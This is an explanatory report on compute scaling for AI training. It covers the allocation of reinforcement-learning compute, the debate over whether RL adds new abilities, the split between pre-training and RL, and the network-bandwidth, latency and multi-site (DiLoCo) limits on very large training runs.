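A developer can use a fixed RL budget to attempt each task more often, include more tasks in each batch, or update the model more times. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared these options in about 120,000 hours of runs on Nvidia H200 chips, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They counted compute in rollouts:

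total rollouts = tasks per batch × rollouts per task × number of updates

The best number of rollouts per task rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On easy problems, which the original model solved 30 to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and using 2,048 gave no further improvement. With few rollouts per task, the model improved quickly but then stopped improving. The number of tasks in each batch mattered much less. On easy problems, the final results varied by 9.2% with the number of rollouts per task but by only 1.9% with the number of tasks per batch.

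On easy problems, extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable, so that it solved a problem four times out of four. On hard problems, they helped it find rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 99% chance. Yet the number of rollouts per problem that gave the best average score was lower on hard problems than on easy ones. The model could not solve many of the hard problems even with hundreds of attempts, so it was better to update it more often and learn from the problems it could sometimes solve.

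Khatri and colleagues found no clear effect from the number of rollouts per task, but they tried only 8 to 32, with a fixed total batch. Cheng and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with this, tried up to 2,048 and let the total batch grow to 65,536. The number of rollouts per task probably matters only when it varies over a wide range and the compute budget is large.

The supply of tasks also limited how much compute was useful. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of rollouts per task fell from 512 to 256, and using 512 made the model worse on new problems. The model had overfitted, as language models do when they are trained on a small text too many times. Extra RL compute is therefore more useful when there are more tasks, at least in runs that repeat the same problems many times.

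Scoring also takes compute. A program can check a math answer with very little, but judging each step of the reasoning requires running a second model, called a process reward model. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided fixed compute budgets among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring, for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With simple scoring rules, the 3-billion-parameter model earned the highest training scores when updates took about 72% of the arithmetic. With a process reward model, the best share was about 44%, partly because the second model used some of the budget.

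The best split of compute may depend on the test. On two sets of math questions, the most update-heavy runs often gave the most correct answers, but runs with fewer updates scored higher when a model graded the quality of the reasoning. The differences in correct answers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The best results for the five scoring methods ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, where chance could easily move a score by two points. Wilhelm and Kao also used only two rollouts per task, so their percentages are a poor guide for larger runs. Their method of accounting for compute is more useful, because two runs with the same total can use it very differently.

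### Predictable results in two games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for similar regularities outside language models. They trained neural networks to play Starpilot and Craftax, two video games with randomly generated levels. They fitted formulas to runs of up to 1e17 FLOP, then tested the formulas on runs with 10 and 100 times as much compute.

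The best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 2.7 times larger and needed about 3.7 times as much play. This is close to the even split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. At 1e18 FLOP, the predicted size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but neither error made much difference to how well the model played.

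Average game scores were hard to predict because they do not rise smoothly as a model learns. Zheng and colleagues instead used Elo, the chess rating system. They ran every trained model on the same 1,024 levels and compared the models in pairs, counting the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. With a gain of that size, a model beats one trained with a tenth of the compute on nearly 80% of levels.

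At 1e19 FLOP, both models were about 80 points below the prediction. In Craftax, the model scored only 98 points more than the best model at 1e18 FLOP, less than half the gain the formula implied. That may be the start of diminishing returns, although one run size is not enough to tell. The Craftax model still earned 54.0% of the maximum score, after about 34 times as much play as the previous best, which earned 20.6%.

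The overall trend also hid a reversal in Craftax, where a larger model did better than a smaller one at 1e14 FLOP, worse at 3e14 and better again at 1e15. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this happened because the models were replacing one skill with another. They had first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing a skill needs no extra capacity, they suggest, so the smaller model benefited from having played more for the same compute. Success rates for the two skills fit this explanation.

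They therefore argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. How well a model learns depends on how the rewards in an environment interact, so a smooth curve in one environment is little help in predicting the next. Cheng and colleagues saw a related problem in math, where progress on some training problems pushed the success rate on others close to zero, even though the model could already solve each of them some of the time. More rollouts per problem made the improvement more even. A developer adding new kinds of tasks to a large RL run therefore can't assume that a curve fitted to the old ones will hold.

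### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

The experiments on language models used far less compute than frontier developers do, and those developers publish little about their own RL runs. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, tried to estimate the returns at the frontier from charts OpenAI had released. He concluded that RL scales much less well than inference, and that most of its benefit comes from letting models reason for longer.

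The main evidence is a pair of charts for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which show its scores on AIME. With 100 times as much inference, so that the model could think for longer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for inference but only about 15 for RL. In the middle of the range,

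score ≈ constant + 30 × log₁₀(inference compute) + 15 × log₁₀(RL compute)

Multiplying RL compute by k then has the same effect as multiplying inference by √k. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this rule, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and its successor, o3. Ord also found that o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, close to the √10-fold reduction the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests, but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI hadn't said how much RL compute GPT-5 used.

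Ord then compared RL with pre-training. According to two earlier estimates, using 100 times the training compute, roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. By the square-root rule, RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to have the same effect. This comparison is the least certain step in the argument because it combines two rough conversion rates, one of which comes from experiments with board games, and a small error in either exponent would change the result by a large factor.

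When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing RL compute tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger, and after that the total grows almost as fast as RL compute itself. Ord thought in November 2025 that leading developers were close to that point, so they would soon be unable to get further gains from scaling RL without a large increase in total compute. This arithmetic holds even if the returns to RL are better than Ord estimated.

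Ord also claims that RL improves models mostly by enabling them to make good use of more tokens. When Anthropic turned a model into its first reasoning model, RL slightly improved answers of the same length, but most of the improvement came from the new model's ability to use about 30 times as many tokens well. A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model, so if Ord is right, RL creates a recurring cost that grows with each advance.

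### How well the argument stands up

The square-root rule rests on very little data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts that lacked full numbers, and that better methods can change the slope. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as the DeepSeek-style recipe's. Both runs were much smaller than those for o1 and o3, so the comparison cannot give a new estimate for the frontier, but it does show that o1's slope is not a fixed property of RL. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of its costs.

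Khatri and colleagues' curve is more favourable to RL than Ord's rule in some ways and less favourable in others. With ScaleRL's steepness, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes only about four times the compute. These percentages are shares of the improvement available to one model on one set of problems, so they aren't comparable with a rise in AIME scores from 20% to 80%. But the curve has a ceiling, and near it even 10,000 times the compute would add almost nothing. Ord's straight line, which he takes to be the middle of an S-curve, has no such limit within the range he measured. A frontier developer can keep raising the ceiling with larger models and new tasks, and the o1 and o3 results may reflect many such changes together.

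The ScaleRL experiments partly support Ord on longer reasoning. Allowing longer rollouts raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. However, the larger model reached 0.710 without longer rollouts, and the standard run improved a great deal under a fixed length limit. Substantial gains are therefore possible without repeatedly raising the maximum length. Rollouts could still grow longer within the limit, so the standard run doesn't show how much the model improved at equal length.

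Ord's rule also treats RL and inference as interchangeable. One reader of his LessWrong post *How well does RL scale* replied that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping, so a model with 10,000 times less RL might never catch up, even with 100 times the inference. Cheng and colleagues' results give this some support. They trained a model on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts before training, and using more rollouts per task increased the number it could solve at least once in several tries. Repeated attempts alone had not been enough, although letting the original model reason for longer on each attempt might have helped.

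Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that users would still have to pay for it. The reader expected people to pay far more for a model that could complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubted that ordinary consumers would. They pay about a dollar a day, and he thought they might accept a tenfold increase but not a thousandfold one, though some businesses might pay more.

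Another reader challenged Ord's explanation for the poor returns. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from RL than from pre-training, mainly because RL gives feedback less often. In ScaleRL's setup, a rollout of up to 14,000 tokens earns a single score, while pre-training gives feedback on every token. But a constant disadvantage cannot explain a shallower slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same progress, its curve on a logarithmic scale would shift to the right without changing shape. The slope would fall only if RL became less efficient as training went on, which could happen if rollouts grew longer. If compute rises 100-fold while rollouts become ten times longer, the model gets only ten times as many rollouts to learn from.

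The recurring cost may also matter less than Ord feared, because the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, took OpenAI's o4-mini about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December and cost about a third as much in total, even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that a given level of capability becomes five to ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, a capability that first costs 1,000 times too much for ordinary users would become affordable in three to four years. The real decline may be slower, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. A developer that wants the next capability now also still has to pay the full cost of both the RL and the longer reasoning.

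## Experiments that vary pre-training and reinforcement learning together

The RL experiments described so far started from a finished language model, so they can't show whether the same compute would have improved the model more if used for pre-training. RL can't replace pre-training entirely, because a model learns from RL only if it sometimes succeeds. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model with random parameters would write any particular ten-token answer about once in 10^51 attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself, but a player has far fewer possible moves each turn than a language model has tokens to choose from, and every game ends in a clear result. For language models, the open questions are how much pre-training should come before RL, and whether RL then adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

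### Chess models with different amounts of both

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* addresses the first question with small models that play chess. The models are small because varying both stages across many large language models would cost too much, and they play chess because a program can check every move. The researchers pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then trained the models on worked examples that list several ways a game might continue and end with the one chosen. In the RL stage, the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward only if every move was correct.

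For RL, the researchers used four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and started from copies saved after different amounts of pre-training. This gave 36 runs. They described the share of medium-difficulty puzzles solved at the first attempt with this formula:

share solved = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

C is the RL compute in FLOP and L is the loss at the end of pre-training. The first term is the share solved after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted first term was

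f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

A model with a loss of 0.55 would solve 14% of the puzzles after that much RL, and a model with a loss of 0.50 would solve 24%. Before RL, according to a rougher fit, the same two models would solve 6% and 10%. RL therefore widens the better pre-trained model's lead from 4 percentage points to 10. The slope g also rises by about 1.7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in pre-training tokens, and by somewhat less for a tenfold increase in model size.

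Unlike the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues, the formula has no ceiling, because most of the runs were too short to level off. Only the runs with the ten 20-million-parameter models were long enough to estimate one. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss.

To find the best split, the researchers combined this formula with a Chinchilla-style loss formula fitted to chess. RL's best share of total compute rose from about 20%, at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best, to about 28%, at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best. Based on their fitted exponents, pre-training compute grows roughly 60-fold between those two budgets and RL compute grows roughly 100-fold. The best number of pre-training tokens stayed close to what it would be without RL. Small deviations from RL's best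 share barely change the results.

At small budgets, starting RL early on a weak model did not make up for the lost pre-training. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the budget in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew.

The direction of this shift is more likely than the percentages to hold for language models. When the researchers left out all the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was about 5 points, compared with 2 points when they left out one run at a time. Chess loss also falls faster with extra data than text loss does. The formula divides up FLOP rather than chip time. If RL achieves half the utilisation of pre-training, 28% of the FLOP takes 44% of the chip time, so a developer short of chip-hours should do less RL than the formula implies.

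The researchers repeated part of the experiment in text. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical, and ran RL on copies saved along the way. As before, lower pre-training loss predicted better results after RL, and copies trained on more tokens improved faster. They used only one model size, so the experiment does not show the best split for text.

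### New abilities or better reliability

If RL only makes a model more reliable, the pre-trained model sets the limit on what it can ever do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems and the base model, meaning the model before RL, solves each of them 5% of the time. RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. The average scores are then:

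| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

RL makes the model nine times better on the first attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test than the RL-trained model if it has enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in math, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a math test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses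 do not explain the result.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL reuses solutions the base model could already write. But distillation from a stronger model improved results however many attempts the model was given. They tried up to 32 rollouts per problem in RL training and left open whether much more RL would change the outcome.

The ProRL study (2025) trained for longer and reported the opposite, that RL can extend what a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises this side of the dispute as the view that a model can find new solutions if it has unfamiliar tasks and enough training time.

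Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on how hard the problems are. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model rarely solved the hardest test problems even with 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model solved them reliably within 16.

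The chess models showed both effects. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. As a result, RL barely improved the larger models' rate of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, and extra pre-training often improved it more.

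A falling pass@k can also hide new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts before RL. During training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise it further, but makes the model rely on fewer kinds of solution. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. With most RL methods, the model learns nothing from such problems,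 so the researchers penalised all the failed attempts.

Their full method raised pass@256 on the AIME 2025 math competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30. On two other difficult tests, the gains were 0 and 0.2 points. This is good evidence that RL need not narrow a model's abilities, but weak evidence that it can widen them much. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts from adding a teacher's guidance on problems near the model's limit. Some of that improvement may come from the teacher's knowledge, as it can when a model trains on synthetic text written by a stronger model.

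RL may add more when a model has to use tools over several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search for information. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the base model. It solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. If RL had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search model, which after three rounds of RL scored higher with its best of two attempts than the base model did with its best of sixteen.

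On long tasks, the distinction between ability and reliability matters much less in practice. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. RL might have taught the model nothing new about any single step, but the model could now do a task that it almost never completed before.

### Few tasks, and the same tasks many times

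RL can reuse a task more easily than pre-training can reuse a text, because the model writes new rollouts each time. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with about 7,500 math problems, the benefit of reuse still ran out early. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the problems, the average first-attempt score on two outside tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Success on the training problems kept rising, and by the end 64% of the training weight went to problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight, up from 16%.

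Chen and colleagues did not run the same training with new problems, so repetition may not be the only reason for the plateau. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tan and colleagues (2025) compared repeated with new math problems and found that up to 25 passes over the same problems worked nearly as well as training on new ones.

Bauer and colleagues tested how little data RL needs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 to 500 computer-generated tasks, either all easy or a mixture of easy, medium and hard. Two of their three kinds of task were counting problems and questions about moving objects on a grid. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly:

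| Training tasks | Counting, easy | Counting, mixed | Grid, easy | Grid, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 31.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 100 | 21.9 | 44.2 | 49.9 | 56.6 |
| 200 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 56.7 | 54.3 |
| 500 | 44.2 | 35.5 | 53.1 | 55.7 |

Training on 100 mixed counting tasks worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, and training on 100 mixed grid tasks doubled the model's score. The decline with 500 mixed counting tasks may be due to too little training rather than too many tasks. Every run for a given kind of task had the same number of updates, so the model practised each task a fifth as often with 500 tasks as with 100, and it was still improving when training stopped. Bauer and colleagues ran each setup only once, with 200 test questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

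On the third kind of task, problems about networks of connected points, the best score was only 36.5%, up from 29.4%. Many rollouts reached the 2,048-token limit before giving a usable answer. This limit probably held back progress more than the number of tasks did.

These results show that a model can learn a narrow skill from very few tasks if their difficulty is well chosen. A frontier run has to improve many skills at once, so a few hundred tasks may not be enough.

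### Where the next unit of compute does more

In the chess formula, each doubling of RL compute adds the same number of points. Going from 1% to 2% of the budget therefore helps as much as going from 20% to 40%, with a twentieth of the additional compute. If the same holds for language models, RL is the better use of extra compute when a developer has done little RL so far and the model already solves some of the tasks.

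Pre-training becomes the better use of compute once RL gets close to its ceiling, or when the model fails so often that RL has little to reinforce. It is also better for tasks where a program can check answers with little compute and users can run many attempts, because pass@k responds more to pre-training. But a larger model uses more compute per rollout, and Wilhelm and Kao point out that the same RL budget therefore covers fewer rollouts and updates.

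The supply of tasks and text can change how a developer should divide compute between pre-training and RL. A developer that keeps training on problems its model already solves may gain nothing from more RL compute until it finds harder or more varied ones. A developer that has run out of new text has a reason to move compute into RL, but the shortage affects RL too. In both the chess and the math experiments, models pre-trained on fewer tokens improved more slowly under RL.

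## Calculations of the network limit, and tests of ways around it

Extra chips speed up training only if the network can carry their partial results quickly enough. Researchers can't test this for future runs, which would need millions of chips, so they calculate how much data the chips must exchange and compare it with the capacity of the links. Others train smaller models with far less communication between chips and measure how much this reduces the models' quality.

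### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each training step, the groups average their gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter changes.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across chips. Each chip then has only part of the layer's result, so the chips must add their parts together at every layer before continuing.

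Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a different set of layers. Each chip passes its results for every token to the chip with the next layers, and gradients travel the other way in the backward pass.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains alternative sub-networks called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's data has to travel to the chip that holds the expert it needs.

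Suppose the example model, with 400 billion parameters on 16,000 chips, has 120 layers and a width of 20,000, meaning that it passes on 20,000 numbers per token from layer to layer. Each copy occupies 128 chips, arranged as 16 pipeline stages with 8 chips sharing every layer, so the cluster holds 125 copies. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, give formulas for the traffic. With 16 million tokens per step and 2 bytes per number, they come to:

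| Method | Numbers sent per step, whole cluster | Data received per chip per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2 × parameters × (copies − 1) | 12 GB |
| Tensor | 4 × tokens × layers × width × (chips per layer − 1) | 134 GB |
| Pipeline | 2 × tokens × width × (stages − 1) | 1.2 GB |
| Expert | up to 2 × tokens × width × (layers − 1) | up to 10 GB |

The last row is for a mixture-of-experts model of the same width and depth that uses one expert per token.

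Tensor parallelism requires GPUs to exchange by far the most data. Sending 134 gigabytes over links of 50 gigabytes per second would take 2.7 seconds of a six-second step. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where an H100's links are about nine times faster.

Pipeline parallelism needs the least, but it can leave chips idle. The last chips in the chain have nothing to do until the first results reach them, so engineers cut each copy's share of the batch into pieces and send them through one after another. With a simple schedule,

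idle share = (stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + pieces)

With 16 pipeline stages, the chips are idle 48% of the time if the batch is split into 16 pieces, and 10% if it is split into 128. A newer schedule removes the idle time with as few as 31 pieces. But very small pieces are inefficient, because a chip has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each one. Both data and pipeline parallelism therefore work best when every copy of the model has plenty of tokens to process.

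### More chips with the same batch

Each chip in the example holds a 128th of the model, or about 3.1 billion parameters, along with 6.25 gigabytes of gradients. To average these gradients with those from the other copies of the model, each chip must receive about twice that much data, first as the chips add up the gradients and then as they share the totals. At 50 gigabytes per second this takes 0.25 seconds, a small part of a six-second step.

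With ten times the chips and the same batch, there are ten times as many copies, and each processes a tenth as many tokens. The arithmetic now takes 0.6 seconds, but every chip still exchanges the same number of gradients, which still takes 0.25 seconds. If the exchange starts only after the arithmetic finishes, the chips spend 29% of their time waiting. With a hundred times the chips, they would wait 81% of the time. Even if the arithmetic and the exchange overlapped perfectly, a step could never take less than 0.25 seconds, so a hundred times the chips would make training at most 24 times faster.

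Ten times as many tokens per step would bring the arithmetic back to six seconds, but 160 million is probably far above the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a step makes half of the maximum progress. With a batch ten times larger, it makes 91%, so the developer processes ten times as many tokens for only 1.8 times the progress.

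The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the model's remaining errors are subtler and it takes more text to detect them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the sixth root of training compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute allows a batch about three times larger. Their formula gives about 9 million tokens for the example run, somewhat below the 16 million that Meta used. DeepSeek's researchers reported much faster growth, roughly as the cube root of compute, although they had trained many of their models on more text than was compute-optimal. The choice between these two growth rates affects the network limit more than any hardware detail.

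### The bandwidth limit, at about 1e28 FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run could be before chips started to wait for data. They reduced the model to its matrix multiplications and assumed 20 training tokens per parameter. The servers each had eight Nvidia V100, A100 or H100 chips and were joined by a slower network called InfiniBand. A program searched for the best combination of the four methods at each cluster size. They ignored chip failures and assumed that tokens spread evenly among experts, so the results are optimistic in those respects.

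A server in such a run holds a square block of a layer's weights. Its arithmetic per token grows with the area of the block, while the data it must exchange grows only with the width. Small blocks therefore leave too little arithmetic to cover the communication. The two take equal time at a width of

w = 4C / (3B)

C is how many multiply-adds the server can do per second, and B is how many numbers it can receive from the network per second. For a server with eight H100s, w is about 26,400. The server also needs to process about 590 tokens at a time, or its own memory becomes the bottleneck.

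These two minimum sizes limit how many servers can share the work, and so how much compute fits into the available time. With a batch of b tokens, L layers, a duration of t seconds and n tokens at a time, the largest efficient run is

FLOP = (1/480) × [(b/L) × C × t / (w² × n)]²

With a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, this gives 2e28 FLOP for H100 servers. The full simulation, which allowed the batch and the number of layers to grow, gave the same figure for ordinary models and 7e28 for mixture-of-experts models. At that size, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

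The limit was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3e28 FLOP for ordinary models. An H100 server does about three times as much arithmetic per second as an A100 server but has only twice the network bandwidth. In the formula, doubling the bandwidth between servers multiplies the limit by 16, while doubling chip speed without improving the chips' links or memory divides it by 16.

Larger runs remain possible, but each additional chip adds less useful compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times the chips would then provide about five times the useful compute, so a developer with enough money could keep scaling up for some time.

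Better links raise the limit to about 1e30 FLOP. In the simulation, when all the H100s were connected by the fast links found inside a server, utilisation stayed high up to 4e29 FLOP for ordinary models and 7e29 FLOP for mixtures of experts. Beyond that, more bandwidth barely helps, because the delay of each message matters more than its size.

### The latency limit, at about 1e31 FLOP

A model has to finish one layer before it starts the next, and one step before it starts the next. No number of chips can shorten this chain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the minimum time for one matrix multiplication at 9 microseconds, about half for starting the calculation on a chip and half for communication. Each layer in their simplified model needs two multiplications in the forward pass and at least two more in sequence in the backward pass. With 100 layers, a step takes at least

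4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months contain about 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could process about 9e15 tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters. By the usual rule for training compute, that run would take about 2e31 FLOP. Keeping the chips busy requires a slower schedule, which lowers the limit to about 3e30 FLOP, a ninth as much.

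These figures depend on the square of the batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give them a margin of one or two orders of magnitude. With DeepSeek's faster growth in batch size, runs stayed efficient up to 3e33 FLOP, about 100,000 times the main estimate. In an August 2024 analysis, Epoch AI assumed batches of at least 60 million tokens and runs of up to nine months, and placed the latency limit between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI took some of its measurements and assumptions from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

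Money would probably run out before the latency limit matters. At September 2024 rental prices, a training run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### What rack-scale systems change

Since 2025, developers have been installing systems that join a whole rack of chips with fast links. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72, compared with eight in the servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. Their formula gives a rough idea of the effect:

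- A group with nine times as many chips raises the limit 81-fold if nothing else changes.
- Each chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100. If the links between racks still carry 50 gigabytes per second per chip, this lowers the limit about 39-fold.
- Memory about 2.4 times as fast raises the limit nearly sixfold.

Together, these changes raise the limit about 12-fold, from 2e28 to 2e29 FLOP. Doubling the bandwidth between racks would raise it another 16-fold, to about the level where latency becomes the limit. This extrapolates from a simplified formula and assumes the batch stays at 4 million tokens.

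The largest runs of 2025 used roughly 5e26 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a three-month run would reach the limit for H100 servers in late 2027 and the limit for these racks in 2029. By this calculation, bandwidth inside a well-built cluster doesn't restrict the size of runs today, though slow links or a poor division of the work can still waste much of a cluster's compute.

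### Dividing a run among distant sites

A developer that can't get enough electricity at one site may want to spread a run over several. Distance need not prevent this, because data parallelism needs only one exchange of gradients per step. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis considered US data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where each synchronisation would take 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could then have 240 million steps, and with 60 million tokens in each, latency would allow 6e31 FLOP.

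Bandwidth between sites is a tighter limit, but developers can buy more of it. A single 2024 switch, carrying 51.2 terabits per second, would limit the largest run to about 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second between pairs of sites to be achievable by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

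Ordinary training needs very fast connections between sites. In the example run, each site would send 800 gigabytes of gradients and receive 800 gigabytes of totals every six seconds. Over a 5-gigabit-per-second link, sending the gradients and then receiving the totals would take 43 minutes.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, which makes slow links usable by exchanging data less often:

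1. All the sites start with the same parameters. Each trains its own copy on different text for a fixed number of steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the sites average these differences.
3. The software treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. All the sites then continue from the result.

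The original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the example run, 500 steps take 50 minutes, so a 43-minute transfer would fit if it could run while the chips kept training. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, sends the model in pieces so that training can continue during the transfer. It also shortens each number to 4 bits and reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold overall.

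DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because the copies of the model become different from each other between exchanges. To test whether this matters more for large models, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted separate scaling laws for DiLoCo and data-parallel training. These predicted that DiLoCo would often reach a lower loss on the same number of tokens. Tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed this, with DiLoCo using less than a hundredth of the communication.

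The advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. From the same results, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one copy to eight does as much harm as losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as centralised training. A run across a dozen sites would need about 1.6 times as much, which is a large increase but might be acceptable if the extra power and chips would otherwise go unused. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds at frontier scale.

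### Training that continues when some chips fail

In standard DiLoCo, every site must wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends its parameters, one piece at a time, to a central program running on ordinary processors. The program waits briefly, then combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more tokens. A group that fails can rejoin later.

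They compared this method, using eight groups, with ordinary training. The table shows average scores, in percent, on seven text tests and seven image tests:

| Run | Text, ordinary | Text, DiLoCo | Images, ordinary | Images, DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| The same, with simulated failures | 69.7 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active parameters, 170 billion tokens | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

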